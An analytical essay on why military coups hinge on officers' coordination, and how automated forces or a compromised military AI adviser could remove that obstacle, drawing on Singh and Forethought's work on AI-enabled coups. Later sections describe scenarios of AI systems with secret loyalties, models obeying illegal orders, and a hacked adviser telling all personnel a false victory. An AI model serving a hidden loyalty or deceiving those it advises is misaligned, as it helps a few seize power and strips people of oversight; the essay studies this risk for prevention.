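# Automated armed forces and the officer coordination problem in coups

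## What coordination problem do officers face in a coup?

When part of an army moves against its government, every officer outside the plot has to decide, often within hours, whether to join, resist or wait. Each officer's best choice depends on what the others do, which none of them can know for sure. Most coups succeed or fail depending on how officers resolve this uncertainty, which an army of software-controlled machines might remove.

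A coup is an illegal, open attempt by the military or other state insiders to remove the sitting executive. Powell and Thyne (2011), who compiled one of the standard lists of coups, count attempts by any member of the elite who belongs to the state apparatus, including civilians. The definition excludes revolutions, civil wars, assassinations by individuals acting alone, and mutinies over unpaid wages.

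Coup attempts were once a common way of changing governments. In Democracy Paradox's *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh, a political scientist at the US Naval War College, estimates that there were around ten a year during the Cold War, about half of them successful. Anderson (2016), in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, cites Singh's finding that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa, 67% in Latin America and half in Asia had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000. Coups are rarer now and cluster in poorer countries, in regimes that are neither firmly democratic nor firmly authoritarian, and in places that have had one before. Burkina Faso, for example, had two in 2022, eight months apart.

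Coup plots start small because the government will probably hear of any plot that many people know about. So, as Good Authority's *Tweeting Turkey* points out, the outcome depends on whom everyone else sides with once the attempt has begun.

### Battle, election or coordination game

Most research on coups concerns their causes. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh instead examined why about half of coups fail, and compared three accounts of what happens during one.

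The first view treats a coup as a battle that the stronger or more competent side wins. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, associates this view with Edward Luttwak's coup handbook, which emphasizes secrecy, speed, intelligence and tactical skill. Singh objects that the two sides come from the same army and want to rule the country, which a civil war would ruin. So they avoid using all the force they have, and when one side starts to lose, it usually surrenders or flees.

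Most of the officers whom Singh interviewed in Ghana told him that their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. This suggests a problem with the idea that a coup resembles an election, in which each officer backs the side he agrees with and the more popular side wins. Orbach heard a historian describe the July 1944 plot against Hitler that way, as a last ballot among the generals, nearly all of whom voted for Hitler.

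Singh sees a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as Good Authority quotes from the book. Officers want to end up on the winning side, since the losers face prison or worse. They also dread fighting one another. Singh says soldiers are haunted by the memory of the Spanish Civil War, which grew out of a coup that neither side could finish. Singh also reports that some officers backed the side that was starting to win even though they preferred the other. If officers think this way, their expectations about one another decide the coup's outcome.

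The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz notes in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* that this would account for two familiar features of coups. Coups rarely involve much bloodshed, because commanders won't sacrifice their soldiers to a lost cause. Plotters also head for the radio station early, although it has little value in a firefight.

### The officer's choice in numbers

Suppose an officer commands a battalion near the capital and hears at dawn that a coup is under way. Give each of the four possible endings a value for that officer:

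| | The coup wins | The coup fails |
|---|---|---|
| The officer joins | +2 | −8 |
| The officer stays loyal | −4 | 0 |

The numbers are invented, but their order is plausible. The worst outcome for an officer is to join a coup that fails, which leads to a court martial and perhaps a firing squad. An officer who stays loyal to a government that falls loses a career or spends some years in prison.

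If the officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*, the expected value of joining is 2*p* − 8(1 − *p*), or 10*p* − 8, and the expected value of staying loyal is −4*p*. Joining is better only if 10*p* − 8 is greater than −4*p*, which means *p* must exceed 8/14, or about 57%.

An officer's politics affect the decision only by changing the size of the payoffs. An officer who despises the plotters might rate joining a winning coup at −1 instead of +2. That is still better than the −4 for opposing it, so this officer also joins once *p* passes 8/11, or about 73%. An enthusiast who rates joining a winning coup at +6 joins once *p* passes 8/18, or about 44%. At a 90% chance of success both join, and at 30% both stay in barracks. Their opinions lead to different choices only between 44% and 73%, which is roughly why Singh can hold that unpopular coups sometimes succeed and popular ones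 sometimes fail.

The decision is a game and not just a gamble because *p* depends on the other officers, who are making the same calculation about this one. If all the officers expect each other to join, *p* is high, they all join, and the coup succeeds. If they all expect loyalty, *p* is low and the coup fails. Each outcome is an equilibrium, meaning that no officer gains by changing course alone. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy organisation Forethought, describes ordinary political calm as an equilibrium of this kind. Soldiers may hate a regime, but each correctly expects the others to arrest anyone who rebels.

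When an officer has no evidence about what the others will do, game theorists use risk dominance to judge which equilibrium to expect. In a simplified version, the rest of the officer corps is a single player whose choice decides whether the coup wins. If the officer thinks that player is equally likely to join or stay loyal, joining has an expected payoff of −3 and staying loyal −2, so loyalty is the safer, or risk-dominant, choice. An officer who joins when the rest stay loyal ends up 8 points worse off than by staying loyal, while one who stays loyal when the rest join ends up 6 points worse off than by joining. With these payoffs, every officer would be better off if all of them joined (+2 each) than if none did (0 each), but they would still stay in barracks because they lack assurance about one another. Plotters therefore start at a disadvantage even in an army that would welcome a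 coup.

Plotters need what game theorists call common knowledge. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it, everybody knows that everybody knows it, and so on. An officer who learns privately that the plotters hold army headquarters doesn't know what other commanders have heard. If the same news comes over national radio, he knows that the other commanders heard it too, and that they know he heard it. In an interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn't Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that a commander who sees a rebel's tweet has no idea how many others in the army have seen it, whereas a broadcast reaches them all at once. Sending each officer a separate private message has the same weakness as a tweet, whether a person or an AI system writes it.

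Singh calls exploiting all this "making a fact". *Seizing Power*, Sutton's (2016) review of Singh's book, describes how the plotters bluff the other officers into believing that most of the army has already joined the coup, and the officers then join too, which makes the bluff true. In the numbers above, the plotters need to raise *p* above 57% for enough officers at the same moment. They can do this with a broadcast, or by a method Davidson takes from Singh's book, in which they call the top commanders into a room, announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and wait. Some of the commanders did agree and some were ambiguous, and when nobody objects, each takes the others' silence for consent.

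The message has to be believable. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that a general who appears on television is persuasive because people assume he wouldn't take that risk unless he expected to win. Defenders can use the same method, as King Juan Carlos did in Spain in 1981 when he went on television in uniform to oppose a coup. Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

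### How good is the evidence?

Singh assembled a dataset of 471 coup attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and conducted about 300 hours of interviews with participants. The main case studies were seven attempts in Ghana. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021), which compares the major datasets, puts the number of successes in Singh's dataset at 238, just over half.

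The most telling pattern Singh finds is that coup attempts from higher ranks are more likely to succeed. Singh compares attempts from the top of the military (usually generals), the middle (majors to colonels) and the bottom (captains and below, including enlisted soldiers). Majors and colonels directly command fighting units, so if force decided coups, they should do at least as well as generals. But generals have more credibility, so other officers can believe them when they claim the army's support.

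Albrecht and colleagues later examined 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. They found that officers who already belonged to the political elite succeeded 76.4% of the time, compared with 29% for those who did not. They grouped officers by political position, which isn't quite the same as rank. Colonel Nasser of Egypt, for example, counts as an outsider in the 1952 coup and an insider in the 1954 one. But the gap is very large, and they too see it as a sign that insiders coordinate better.

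Sutton raises the possibility that higher rank simply brings more hard power, since a general may have more troops and tanks to call on. The statistics can't rule this out, because they rest on only two correlates of success, rank and the outcomes of earlier coups. Capozza (2026) claims in *When Coups Win* that the actors with the least firepower succeed most often, which would count against Sutton's explanation. But Capozza's model raises a different difficulty. In the model, plotters act as soon as the odds justify the risk of hanging, so a success rate near one-half reflects their appetite for risk more than anything about the regimes they attack. By the same reasoning, part of the gap in success rates between generals and lieutenants may come from lieutenants accepting worse odds.

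Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, found that coup attempts from 1950 to 2017 were more likely to succeed when the plotters captured the incumbent leader. This fits the view that coups are battles, but it also fits Singh's view that they are coordination problems, since a captured leader can't go on television to rally the army.

The August 1991 coup attempt in the Soviet Union best distinguishes the two pictures. Eight senior officials, including the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the KGB, wanted to stop President Mikhail Gorbachev from signing a treaty that would give much of the central government's power to the republics. On 18 August they cut the telephone lines to his villa in Crimea and confined him there. They declared a state of emergency and had far more force than any potential opponent in Moscow. According to the Strategy Bridge review, all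 the high-level officers supported them.

The plotters failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic. On 19 August Yeltsin climbed onto a tank and denounced the takeover. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's camp spread the story over the next two days that the plotters were decrepit old men without support and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. Much of this was false, but the plotters grew almost certain that their troops would not obey. At the last moment they called off the attack on the parliament building where Yeltsin's side had gathered, and the coup collapsed soon afterwards. Expectations had changed a great deal while the balance of force had hardly changed, so the collapse is hard to explain with a theory that treats coups as battles.

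The interviews deserve more caution, because it is flattering for an old soldier to remember choosing the side that would avoid bloodshed. Singh told Democracy Paradox that even after interviewing people for around six hours, and then others who knew them, he could not establish why plotters had launched their coups. There is no obvious reason to think the motives of officers who had to choose a side are easier to recover.

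### Did loyalty defeat the Ghana attempt of 1967?

On 17 April 1967, three junior officers led men of a reconnaissance squadron from the town of Ho against the government in Accra. The officers were Lieutenants Samuel Arthur and Moses Yeboah and Second Lieutenant Osei-Poku, and they had 120 men, according to Graphic Online's *April 17 in Ghana’s history*. The government was itself a military council, which had taken power fourteen months earlier in an operation involving about 3,000 soldiers. Arthur's men attacked key points in the capital before dawn. According to Ghana-Net's *Broadcasting House Accra*, they took the national radio station and Arthur announced the coup from its studios. Yeboah shot dead Lieutenant General Emmanuel Kotoka, who commanded the armed forces.

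Singh thinks this tiny force came close to winning because its control of the airwaves created a "fog of coup" in which senior officers were afraid to oppose it. Then mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted the plotters and arrested them. Three weeks later, a firing squad executed Arthur and Yeboah in front of about 20,000 people (NZPA-Reuter, *Executions In Ghana*), the kind of outcome that the −8 in the table represents.

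Rabinowitz finds it odd that Singh counts this case in the theory's favour. The plotters controlled the radio and benefited from the confusion, but the coup still failed because other officers stayed loyal.

The objection counts against the strong claim that officers' convictions don't matter, but not against the weaker claim that most officers wait to see who is winning. Coordination explains why the senior officers hesitated when faced with 120 men and a microphone. It doesn't obviously explain the officers who made the arrests. They may have worked out that three lieutenants could not really have the army behind them, in which case they too acted on expectations. Or they may have been willing to resist whatever the odds. The payoffs allow for such officers. An officer who rates joining a winning coup at −6, worse than the −4 for opposing it, would join only if *p* exceeded 8/6, which is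 impossible for a probability. A few officers like this, close enough to the plotters, can end a coup while everyone else waits.

Orbach's cases also suggest that beliefs about legitimacy help to determine which announcements officers will find credible. In February 1936 young Japanese officers seized much of central Tokyo, and some undecided commanders began to lean toward them until the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. After that, nobody important could back the rebels. As in Singh's account, the order was a public signal from which every officer could infer what the others would do, but it had that power because they all revered the emperor.

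The 2016 coup attempt in Turkey is harder for Singh's theory to explain. The plotters took over the state broadcaster and had a statement read on air, but they still lost. Singh argues that they failed because a newscaster read the statement, no commander put his name to it, and they left another channel running long enough for President Erdoğan to appear on it. This explanation is reasonable, but a theory that can attribute any failure to a poor broadcast is hard to refute.

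### Refusal, numbers and convergence

People often run together three different obstacles to a coup, and they come apart once machines enter the picture.

A conscript may refuse to fire on a crowd out of conscience or fear of a later trial, and can do so without any view about what the rest of the army will do. Neu (2021) treats this kind of defection and coups as different forms of military disloyalty, with different consequences for a protest movement.

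A coup can succeed with surprisingly few people. Davidson imagines a plotter with a tenth of the army who storms the main buildings and silences the key commanders. The other soldiers may prefer the old government, but the plotter can still win as long as they don't know that about one another. In Capozza's model, how much a person matters to a coup depends on their arms, command and closeness to the centre of power, so adding people without these doesn't help.

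Convergence, the human coordination bottleneck, is the need for officers who command separate forces to settle on the same side. It can remain when the other two obstacles are gone. If an army has twenty commanders, each with ample troops who obey him without question, each commander still has to guess what the other nineteen will do. Yevgeny Prigozhin's 2023 mutiny in Russia was roughly this situation. Thousands of armed men followed him towards Moscow, but according to Forking Paths' *Why the Russian Coup Plot Failed*, he lacked generals or leading politicians willing to join him.

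The obstacles affect one another. The Soviet plotters gave up because they expected refusal, and soldiers find it easier to refuse when they think others will. But a technology that prevents disobedience, or lets ten people do the work of a thousand, does not by itself make twenty commanders agree.

### How orders reach a force

Command and control, or C2, is the military's term for the people, procedures, software and communications through which orders reach forces and reports come back. It includes the general and the staff officer who drafts the order, as well as the radio that carries it. When the Soviet plotters isolated Gorbachev, they attacked C2 directly by also cutting his link to the nuclear command system.

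Whoever receives an order needs a way to tell whether it is genuine. A battalion commander may recognise a voice or check a code word. A computer relies on credentials, which are the keys, accounts and certificates that identify an order as coming from someone entitled to give it. In a common arrangement, the sender's device signs each message with a secret key, and the receiving system checks the signature against the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the secret key sent the message, but not that they obtained the key honestly or that the order is lawful. A human officer can still question both, even when the order is properly authenticated.

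When an AI model carries out an order, its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learned in training. A large model has billions of them. Copying the weights copies the model, and anyone who can replace them on a deployed machine can change how it responds to the same order. For example, a drone with altered weights could accept a correctly signed instruction to return to base but fly somewhere else.

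## How would automated forces remove that problem?

An officer hesitates during a coup because he has a lot to lose and can't be sure what the other officers will do. A machine that checks an order's signature and then carries it out has no career and no fear of a firing squad, and its behaviour doesn't depend on what the machine next to it is about to do. The argument that automation removes the human coordination bottleneck starts from this difference. It goes roughly like this:

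1. What a software-run unit does in a coup doesn't depend on which side will probably win.
2. The unit carries out any order that it accepts as valid.
3. So anyone who can issue such orders to many units moves them all together.
4. If those units make up a decisive share of the country's armed force, that person can seize power without any officer's agreement.

A decisive share is the part of the armed force that is enough, in the circumstances, to seize power and deter the rest from intervening.

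A drone's autopilot has no expectations about who will win a coup, but an AI model that can plan a campaign could presumably forecast the winner. The first step of the argument only requires that this forecast not affect whether the model obeys. An officer with the payoffs above joins once the chance of success passes about 57%, whereas a unit whose obedience doesn't depend on its forecast joins even at 1% if the order is valid.

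In the ordinary military coup that Davidson outlines on AXRP, a senior general starts by ordering battalions to seize the important buildings. The general's main difficulty is that human commanders may decide to wait, whereas automated battalions would carry out the order.

### From keeping power to taking it

An early version of the argument was about dictators already in power. The political scientist Heather Roff made it in 2016 on the blog Duck of Minerva, starting from a theory by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that leaders survive by rewarding a "winning coalition", the people whose support they can't do without. Repressive rulers have always had to keep some police and soldiers content, because they need people to carry out the repression, and people take bribes, bear grudges and change sides. Roff argued that autonomous weapons, linked to systems that track people's movements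 and online activity, would do the same work without pay or status, so a leader who had them could intimidate the coalition instead of rewarding it.

Roff anticipated the objection that rulers will always need institutions full of people, and answered that nobody has yet seen a system of repression without human enforcers. That is a fair warning against relying on history, but it doesn't show that such a system would work. Roff also acknowledged that people might rise up against such a system anyway.

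A reader's comment below the post added that a regime could benefit long before full automation. Suppose riot-control robots still need remote human operators. The government would need fewer operators than riot police, and it could check their actions in digital records. It could also put them in a few buildings where a handful of armed loyalists watch many unarmed operators. The loyalty of those guards would then matter most.

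By 2025 the argument had spread to writing about advanced AI in general. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways security forces restrain a government. They can overthrow it, or stand by while someone else does, and they can refuse particular orders. Automation weakens both restraints even if nobody is plotting anything, because a government that only wanted cheaper policing could end up with a force that never refuses its orders.

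*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the problems that very rapid AI progress would bring, treats the ruler's security and the danger of a coup as separate issues. A dictator with a loyal force of drones and robots no longer depends on generals and other supporters who could abandon him. But such a force is also worth stealing, and a foreign enemy, someone at the company that built it, or a politician already in office might take it over by getting into the system that commands it.

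The fullest version of the argument is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Davidson wrote with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They call an AI system singularly loyal when its design openly makes it obey one person or a small group. In one of their scenarios, a military facing a dangerous rival buys AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. In some circumstances the robots therefore obey an illegal order, and the head of state can use them to seize power. (Davidson and his co-authors count this as a coup, although Powell and Thyne's definition leaves out power grabs by a sitting leader.)

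The scenario assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and strategy, and robots that can do all of a soldier's work. In April 2025, the three authors considered such capabilities far beyond existing systems.

### What happens to the chain of command

Full replacement would be gradual. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains how control could become concentrated one layer at a time.

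Armies turn broad orders into specific ones as they pass down the chain of command. An order to take an island becomes a set of coordinates for a ship and a target for a gun crew. A control node is a person or system whose orders the units below carry out, and an army can act together because nearly every node obeys the one above it. But human nodes keep a little independence. They can question an order that doesn't fit what they see, delay a reckless one, or refuse one that is plainly illegal. So when someone with bad intentions takes control of a high node, the nodes below don't automatically obey.

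Automation removes this independence from the bottom up. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones in place of human wingmen, who could have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives an objective, such as suppressing the air defences in a sector, and plans the separate attacks for the rest of the swarm, which moves the nearest human one level further up. Torges sees nothing in principle to stop this process before software fills every position below a single person at the top, and anyone who captured that person's position would control the whole force.

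The danger starts before forces are fully automated, because it depends on how few nodes control a decisive share of them. Torges expects that number to fall even if no one wants it to. Machines don't tire, and a country whose rival has automated its forces will find it hard not to do the same.

The effect on a coup depends, however, on which ranks software replaces. For example, a plotter might need 15 of an army's 25 battalions, which are grouped into five equal brigades. If software replaces everyone below the battalion commanders, no soldier is left to refuse to fire on a crowd, but the plotter still has to win over 15 commanders. If software replaces the battalion commanders as well, the plotter needs only three brigade commanders. The number falls to one only if software also replaces the brigade commanders. A heavily automated army can therefore still have a coordination problem, as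 long as people hold the middle ranks.

### An army of ten units

Partial automation can also change what the remaining officers choose to do. For example, an army might have ten equal units, six of which are enough to seize power. Each human-led unit joins the coup with probability 0.3, independently of the others, and an automated unit under the plotter's control always joins. If the plotter has *k* automated units, the coup needs at least 6 − *k* of the 10 − *k* human-led units.

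With four automated units, for example, the coup fails only if none or just one of the six human-led units joins. The probabilities of these outcomes are 0.7⁶, or about 0.118, and 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵, or about 0.303. That leaves a 58% chance of success. The same calculation gives the other rows:

| Automated units under the plotter's control | Human-led units still needed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
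| 0 | 6 of 10 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 5 of 9 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 4 of 8 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 3 of 7 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 2 of 6 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.83 |
| 6 | none | 1 |

Four machine units can't seize power alone, but they raise the coup's chance of success to just above 57%, the level at which the remaining officers do better by joining. A probability of 0.3 is then no longer a good estimate of how likely each officer is to join. If that probability rises to 0.6, the coup succeeds about 96% of the time. Partial automation can therefore make joining the better choice for officers before there are enough machines to carry out the coup without them.

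The numbers are illustrative, and the steady climb in the table assumes that officers decide independently, which officers in a coordination game don't do. If instead all the human-led units act as a block that joins with probability 0.3, the chance of success stays at 30% with zero to five automated units and rises to 100% at six. Real officers fall somewhere between these cases. The calculation also ignores each officer's own effect on the result, but including it doesn't move the tipping point. An officer still does better by staying loyal when there are three automated units and by joining when there are four.

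The middle column of the table doesn't depend on how the officers' choices are related. With four automated units, the plotter has to win over two commanders instead of six, which is much easier to do in secret.

The remaining officers might not join the coup unless two conditions are met. First, the plotter's control of the four units has to be common knowledge among them, so capturing the machines secretly changes nothing until the plotter reveals it. Second, they have to believe that the winner will still need them afterwards. Forethought warns that a successful coup leader could replace even loyal supporters with AI systems. An officer who foresees this might hold out for the same 73% as the officer who despises the plotters, and the plotter would then need five automated units instead of four.

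### Does a decisive share answer to one person?

The example assumes that the plotter controls every automated unit. If the government controls four such units instead, the plotter needs the support of all six others and succeeds less than once in a thousand attempts. If each side controls two, the plotter's chance of success is about 7%, only slightly higher than in an army with no automated units. Automation helps whoever controls the units, so its effect on coups depends heavily on how a country divides that control.

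Rulers have long divided control of their forces on purpose. Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions about How to Prevent Coups D’état* discusses research by the political scientist Erica De Bruin and reports that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who keep presidential guards, militarised police or other forces outside the military's command. A country could divide its automated forces in the same way, with a separate commander for each force.

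This protection has two weaknesses. First, forces with separate commanders may still run similar software. Forethought expects that if one AI project gets far ahead of the others, its systems could design most military machines and leave the same flaws in many of them. Second, the guard and the army may both answer to the head of state, which makes the sitting leader the hardest case. Dividing the forces makes it harder for a general to take power, but does little to stop a president who commands both from refusing to give it up.

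### Do machines obey without judging?

Today's military AI systems nearly fit this premise. Forethought describes them as designed purely to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for ensuring that the instructions are legal. If a military removed the operators and changed nothing else, the machines would obey anyone with valid credentials.

The premise is less secure for AI systems that could replace officers. A model capable of commanding a brigade could probably recognise a coup, and AI companies already train their models to refuse some harmful requests. Davidson and his co-authors don't expect military systems to be slavishly loyal by default, because they think there will be pressure to make them follow the law and ethical norms as well as commanders' orders.

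They doubt this would be enough, and their reasons seem sound. Many people will be reluctant to let a machine overrule a general on what the law means, especially in a constitutional crisis when authorities disagree about it. A machine will usually have less information about the wider situation than an officer would, and be easier to deceive. A leader with exclusive access to powerful AI advisers could use them to search for the argument most likely to persuade the military systems, perhaps a legal loophole that no human officer would take seriously.

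Automated units also differ from officers in that copies of the same model tend to respond alike when given the same order and the same information. If six units run one model, and there is a 70% chance that it accepts the plotter's order, the plotter has a 70% chance of getting all six. Six officers who each had a 70% chance of obeying, and who decided independently, would all obey only about 12% of the time. A model that refuses reliably would be a stronger barrier than any group of officers, but a plotter who found one wording that the model accepts would gain control of every unit running that model.

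### Are a few battalions enough?

Forethought argues that a coup wouldn't require a fully automated military, because coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. The smaller the share of the military needed for a coup, the sooner automation becomes a practical concern. A battalion usually has several hundred soldiers, but the three cases cited for the claim involved far fewer: 150 soldiers overthrew President Léon M'ba of Gabon, 60 removed President Christophe Soglo of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. All three cases come from one page of De Bruin's 2020 book on preventing coups.

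Gabon is a poor example of a successful coup, because French troops restored M'ba within two days. The coup also took place in February 1964, not in 1963 as cited. The 150 plotters could take the capital from an army that didn't resist, but they couldn't hold it against French troops who were ready to fight and didn't need to guess what Gabonese officers would do.

A list of successful coups also can't show how often such small forces win. In 1967, Lieutenant Arthur's attempt in Accra failed with 120 men, twice as many as removed Soglo later that year.

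These troop numbers don't measure how much force it takes to control a country. Ten soldiers can't overpower an army, so if ten were enough in Ghana, it was because the rest of the army joined them or stood aside. In a passage that opens The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, De Bruin writes that plotters who coordinate extensively in advance may not need to move troops visibly, and can "simply announce that they have taken power". The smallest coups are therefore some of the best evidence that coordination matters.

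Davidson and his co-authors recognise part of this. They list several reasons why other forces might not intervene, including fear of bloodshed, intimidation, apparent popular support, and confusion that lasts until it is too late. But these reasons depend on how people react, and it's unclear how well they would apply to a coup by machines. Some officers would be more afraid of a force that can't lose its nerve. Others might be more willing to shoot, since destroying a drone wouldn't kill a comrade.

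A plotter with a few automated battalions could use the same access to keep the government's other machines switched off, but would still face the human-led units. Those units would stand aside only if their officers expected the coup to succeed, so a plotter who relied on that would still have the coordination problem. To avoid it, the plotter would need enough machines to defeat those units in battle, far more than the equivalent of 60 soldiers.

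## Could software sway officers' expectations while people still hold the weapons?

Plotters who need human-led units could use software to sway the officers' expectations directly. They would then not need autonomous weapons, because the officers would bring their soldiers with them.

Forethought describes a scenario in which a military relies heavily on AI for strategic advice but hasn't fully automated its forces. Several companies supply AI advisers, and most personnel use the same one because it is the best. During a confrontation with a foreign adversary, some high-ranking officials, including the few officers cleared to use the most advanced hacking tools, decide that the civilian government is about to do irreparable damage to national security. They hack the adviser and make it tell all military personnel at once that a coup has broad support in the military and is already complete.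 They then seize the main government buildings without serious opposition from the military.

The plotters wouldn't need to break into the adviser if someone had already built in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its apparent commander. Forethought also suggests that they could hack military communications and use them to make the coup look unstoppable. This would also let them block true reports, such as a brigade commander's message that he is still loyal.

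In all these versions, officers still decide based on what they expect other officers to do, and the plotters create that expectation, as they do when "making a fact" over the radio.

### Is an AI adviser like a radio station?

In a newspaper interview that the Kellogg Institute quotes, Singh advises plotters to broadcast "We've already won" rather than ask for support. The false message in Forethought's scenario follows this advice.

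On 30 April 2019, the Venezuelan opposition leader Juan Guaidó posted a video calling on officers to turn against President Nicolás Maduro. The uprising fizzled within 12 hours, as Sabatini recounts in *In Venezuela, Waiting for Guaidó* (2019), and the defence minister publicly backed Maduro. In GZERO Media's *Why Juan Guaidó's "Coup" Failed*, Singh pointed out that hardly anyone reads Twitter at five in the morning, and that no commander wants state intelligence to see him following Guaidó. He estimated that a viral tweet reaches 2% of the population over five days.

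A military's own AI adviser would have none of these disadvantages. Officers would need it open for their work, reading it would not make anyone look disloyal, and a message could reach all of them within seconds.

A message from a software adviser is still less public than a radio broadcast. An officer who reads it sees only his own screen, and he knows that such systems give different people different answers. The adviser could tell him that everyone has received the same message, but he would have to take that on trust too.

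The message's effect depends on whether he believes it. The officer from the earlier example joins once he thinks the coup has a better than 57% chance of winning. Suppose he starts at 30%, and thinks the adviser would report a victory in 90% of the coups that go on to win and 10% of those that lose. After the message, his estimate rises to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.07), or about 79%, and he joins without needing to know what anyone else has read. If he suspects tampering, and thinks he would see the same message in half of all losing coups, his estimate rises only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.35), or about 44%, and he stays loyal.

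A public message can therefore sway even officers who don't believe it, while a private one sways only those who trust it. Suppose a message claims that a brigade has joined the coup, and an officer knows this is false because his brother commands that brigade. If the message came to him alone, he would ignore it. If it went out on national radio, he has to consider how many other commanders know it is false. If he thinks most of them will believe it and join, he does better by joining too.

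### What the formal models add

This is roughly what game theorists mean when they say that people overreact to public information, giving it more weight than its accuracy deserves because they know others are acting on it. Casper and Tyson (2014), in *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat*, build a model in which the public signal is a protest. A large crowd shows all the members of the elite at once how many citizens oppose the leader, which helps them coordinate a coup. The model implies that protests should help plotters more where the media are free, and in the data they examined, protests did have a stronger effect on coups in those countries. Those were real protests, though, so the data can't show how well a fabricated signal would work. One plausible reading is that a lie is only likely to be effective if its source is honest most of the time. An AI adviser that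 officers have relied on for years would meet that condition.

A regime's history is also a public signal. In Little's model (*Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, 2017), once a regime has survived a coup attempt, it is common knowledge among officers that the regime is fairly strong. They may then never rebel, however unhappy they become, because each expects the others not to. The model also has equilibria in which later coups occur. If the model is right, a false claim of victory should work best against a new government, because officers have little shared experience of it.

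Better private information seems to matter much less. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) fits a coordination model to coups between 1950 and 2021. In the model, each potential participant gets a separate, imperfect reading of the regime's strength. The paper estimates that if information had been more reliable by one standard deviation on its index, the number of successful coups would have stayed at about 173 out of 398, while the number of attempts that drew wide participation and failed anyway would have fallen from three to about one.

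The estimate is based on only three coups, and Baker and colleagues had to infer participation from whether the dataset labels a coup as conspiratorial or popular. But the result makes sense, because the main effect of an honest adviser that gave each officer a clearer private picture would be to keep some of them from joining a doomed coup. The estimate doesn't cover a lie that reaches everyone, because the officers' readings in the model are independent and correct on average.

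### Turkey, July 2016

Late on 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish armed forces moved against President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan. Kozak, Pavlik and Cafarella (2016), in *Failed Coup Attempt in Turkey*, report that army and gendarmerie units seized Istanbul's main airport, bridges across the Bosphorus and the headquarters of the General Staff in Ankara, while aircraft struck government buildings. Over the next few hours, the two sides put out competing accounts of who was in charge:

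| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| 11:02 p.m. | Prime Minister Binali Yıldırım calls the channel NTV and describes an illegal action against the government |
| 12:13 a.m. | A newsreader on TRT, the state broadcaster, reads the plotters' declaration that they have taken control |
| 12:20 a.m. | The defence minister says that the plotters are outside the chain of command and that the declaration is fake |
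| About 12:25 a.m. | Erdoğan speaks by video call on CNN Türk and asks people to take to the streets |
| 1:10 a.m. | General Ümit Dündar, commander of the First Army, speaks against the coup |

The times come from Hürriyet Daily News' *Timeline of Turkey's failed coup attempt* and two articles in the pro-government Daily Sabah, *Chronology of the fizzled coup attempt in Turkey* (2016) and a later one. Sources differ by a few minutes on when Erdoğan's call began.

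The plotters put a lot of effort into their broadcast. According to Yeni Şafak's *July 15 Coup Attempt 2.14 The occupation of TRT* (2016), another pro-government account, about 300 soldiers occupied the TRT building. Lieutenant Colonel Ümit Gençer changed out of camouflage into ceremonial uniform to read the declaration, but a newsreader, Tijen Karaş, read it instead, at gunpoint, on behalf of a "Peace at Home Council" that viewers had never heard of. The plotters had been holding the chief of the General Staff, Hulusi Akar, since about 11:30 p.m., but they never put him on air. So officers watching TRT learned that somebody controlled the studio, but very little about which commanders had joined.

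The plotters also declared victory late, 71 minutes after the prime minister had gone on television to call their action illegal. Such a claim is unusually easy to refute, because one free and defiant minister is enough to show that the fight isn't over.

Erdoğan's whereabouts were uncertain in the early hours of the coup, according to The Express Tribune. When he video-called CNN Türk, the presenter held her phone up to the studio camera and pressed a microphone to its speaker, according to Middle East Eye, and viewers could see that he was alive and free. But they could also take the call as a sign of weakness, because a president who controlled the capital would presumably have used a studio. A commentator at Talking Points Memo wrote that night, in *Update on Turkey* (2016), that "when you're Facetiming, you're losing", and that the Turkey experts he trusted thought the military had succeeded.

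The crowds that answered the call probably made its meaning clearer. They were a public signal, like the protests in Casper and Tyson's model, but they favoured the government. Yeni Şafak reports that plotters raided CNN Türk and cut its broadcast, but that police and a crowd outside the building got it back on air. General Dündar's statement may have mattered more to officers than anything Erdoğan said, because Dündar commanded an army and had publicly taken a side.

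The sequence of events fits Singh's theory that expectations decide coups, but it doesn't prove it. The timelines record what people said and when, not what undecided officers believed. Police and loyal troops were also retaking buildings by force, which fits the view that coups are battles. The case does show how hard it is for plotters to control what people hear. They held the state broadcaster, but their opponents out-argued them on private channels. Plotters who controlled every AI adviser in the military would have the same difficulty as long as officers could still watch private television channels.

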